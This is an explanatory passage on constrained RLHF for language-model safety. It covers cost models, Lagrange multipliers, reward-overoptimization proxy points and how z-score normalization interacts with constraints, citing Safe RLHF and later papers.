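A developer who wants to preserve information about how harmful a response is can train a separate cost model. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators which of two responses was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. The annotators also labelled each response safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm.

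The comparisons train the cost model in the usual Bradley–Terry way. The safety labels set its zero point, because training treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is 0. An unsafe response should be rated more harmful than the borderline one, and a safe response less harmful. This is the same method as the outside option, applied to harm. A cost of 2 implies an 88% chance that annotators would call the response unsafe.

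Dai and colleagues would ideally require every response to have a cost of at most 0. They found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average cost instead. Training then maximizes

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

The multiplier λ sets how much a unit of harm counts against reward. Training raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average falls below. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, estimates the average cost with a moving average of the cost model's raw output. If training replaced each cost with its rank within its group, that average would stay constant, and λ would either grow indefinitely or shrink towards zero, whatever the model did.

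After three rounds of training, annotators judged 2.45% of the model's responses to the test prompts harmful, down from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B, the original model. A rule that only required improvement on Alpaca-7B could have allowed more than half the responses to be harmful. Each round also added training data, which from the second round on included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harm, so the drop can't be attributed to the constraint alone. A separate test compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and moderate weights also did worse than the learned multiplier.

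A version of the cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86% of responses correctly, so it misjudged about one in seven. That may be accurate enough to control an average over many responses, but it is weak protection if the same score is used to decide whether to release a particular answer.

The average can also hide rare but severe failures. If 95% of responses have a cost of −5 and 5% have a cost of 10, the average is −4.25, which meets a limit of 0. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that address this weakness. HC-RLHF requires the safety limit to hold with high statistical confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method trades off reward against cost as the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters.

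### Constraints on several rewards

Developers can also use constraints to decide when to stop pursuing a reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using one reward for similarity to a human reply and another for matching its intent. As either reward rose, other automatic measures of text quality first improved and then declined. They called this turning point a proxy point and gave each reward its own multiplier to keep that reward's average from passing it. Within-group ranks look the same before and after the turning point, so a program that kept only ranks couldn't detect it.

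Finding a safety threshold requires an independent measure of quality and scores with a stable zero. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimum levels for several rewards estimated from Bradley–Terry comparisons. Each minimum needs an anchor, such as safety labels or the reference model's average score.

Constrained training can still use normalization if the multipliers are updated from raw costs. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) defines each cost as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the violation rate and a limit of 0.01 means 1%. The method uses the raw rate to adjust the multiplier and z-scores to update the model.

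Girgis and colleagues show that if a program adds the weighted reward and costs before dividing by the standard deviation of the total, raising one multiplier also changes the divisor, which changes the weight of every other term. Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 1 and one response in eight breaks the rule. With equal multipliers, the reward's z-score then counts three times as much as the cost's. Computing separate z-scores before adding them makes the two count equally. They acknowledge that this no longer optimizes exactly the original objective, but report that it kept their models closer to the limits in a grid game, simulated driving and maths.

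Their method doesn't discourage violations when every response in a group breaks the rule. The raw violation rate raises the multiplier, but the costs' z-scores are all zero, so the larger multiplier has no effect on that group. Song and colleagues' veto doesn't subtract the group mean, so it still discourages all of those responses.
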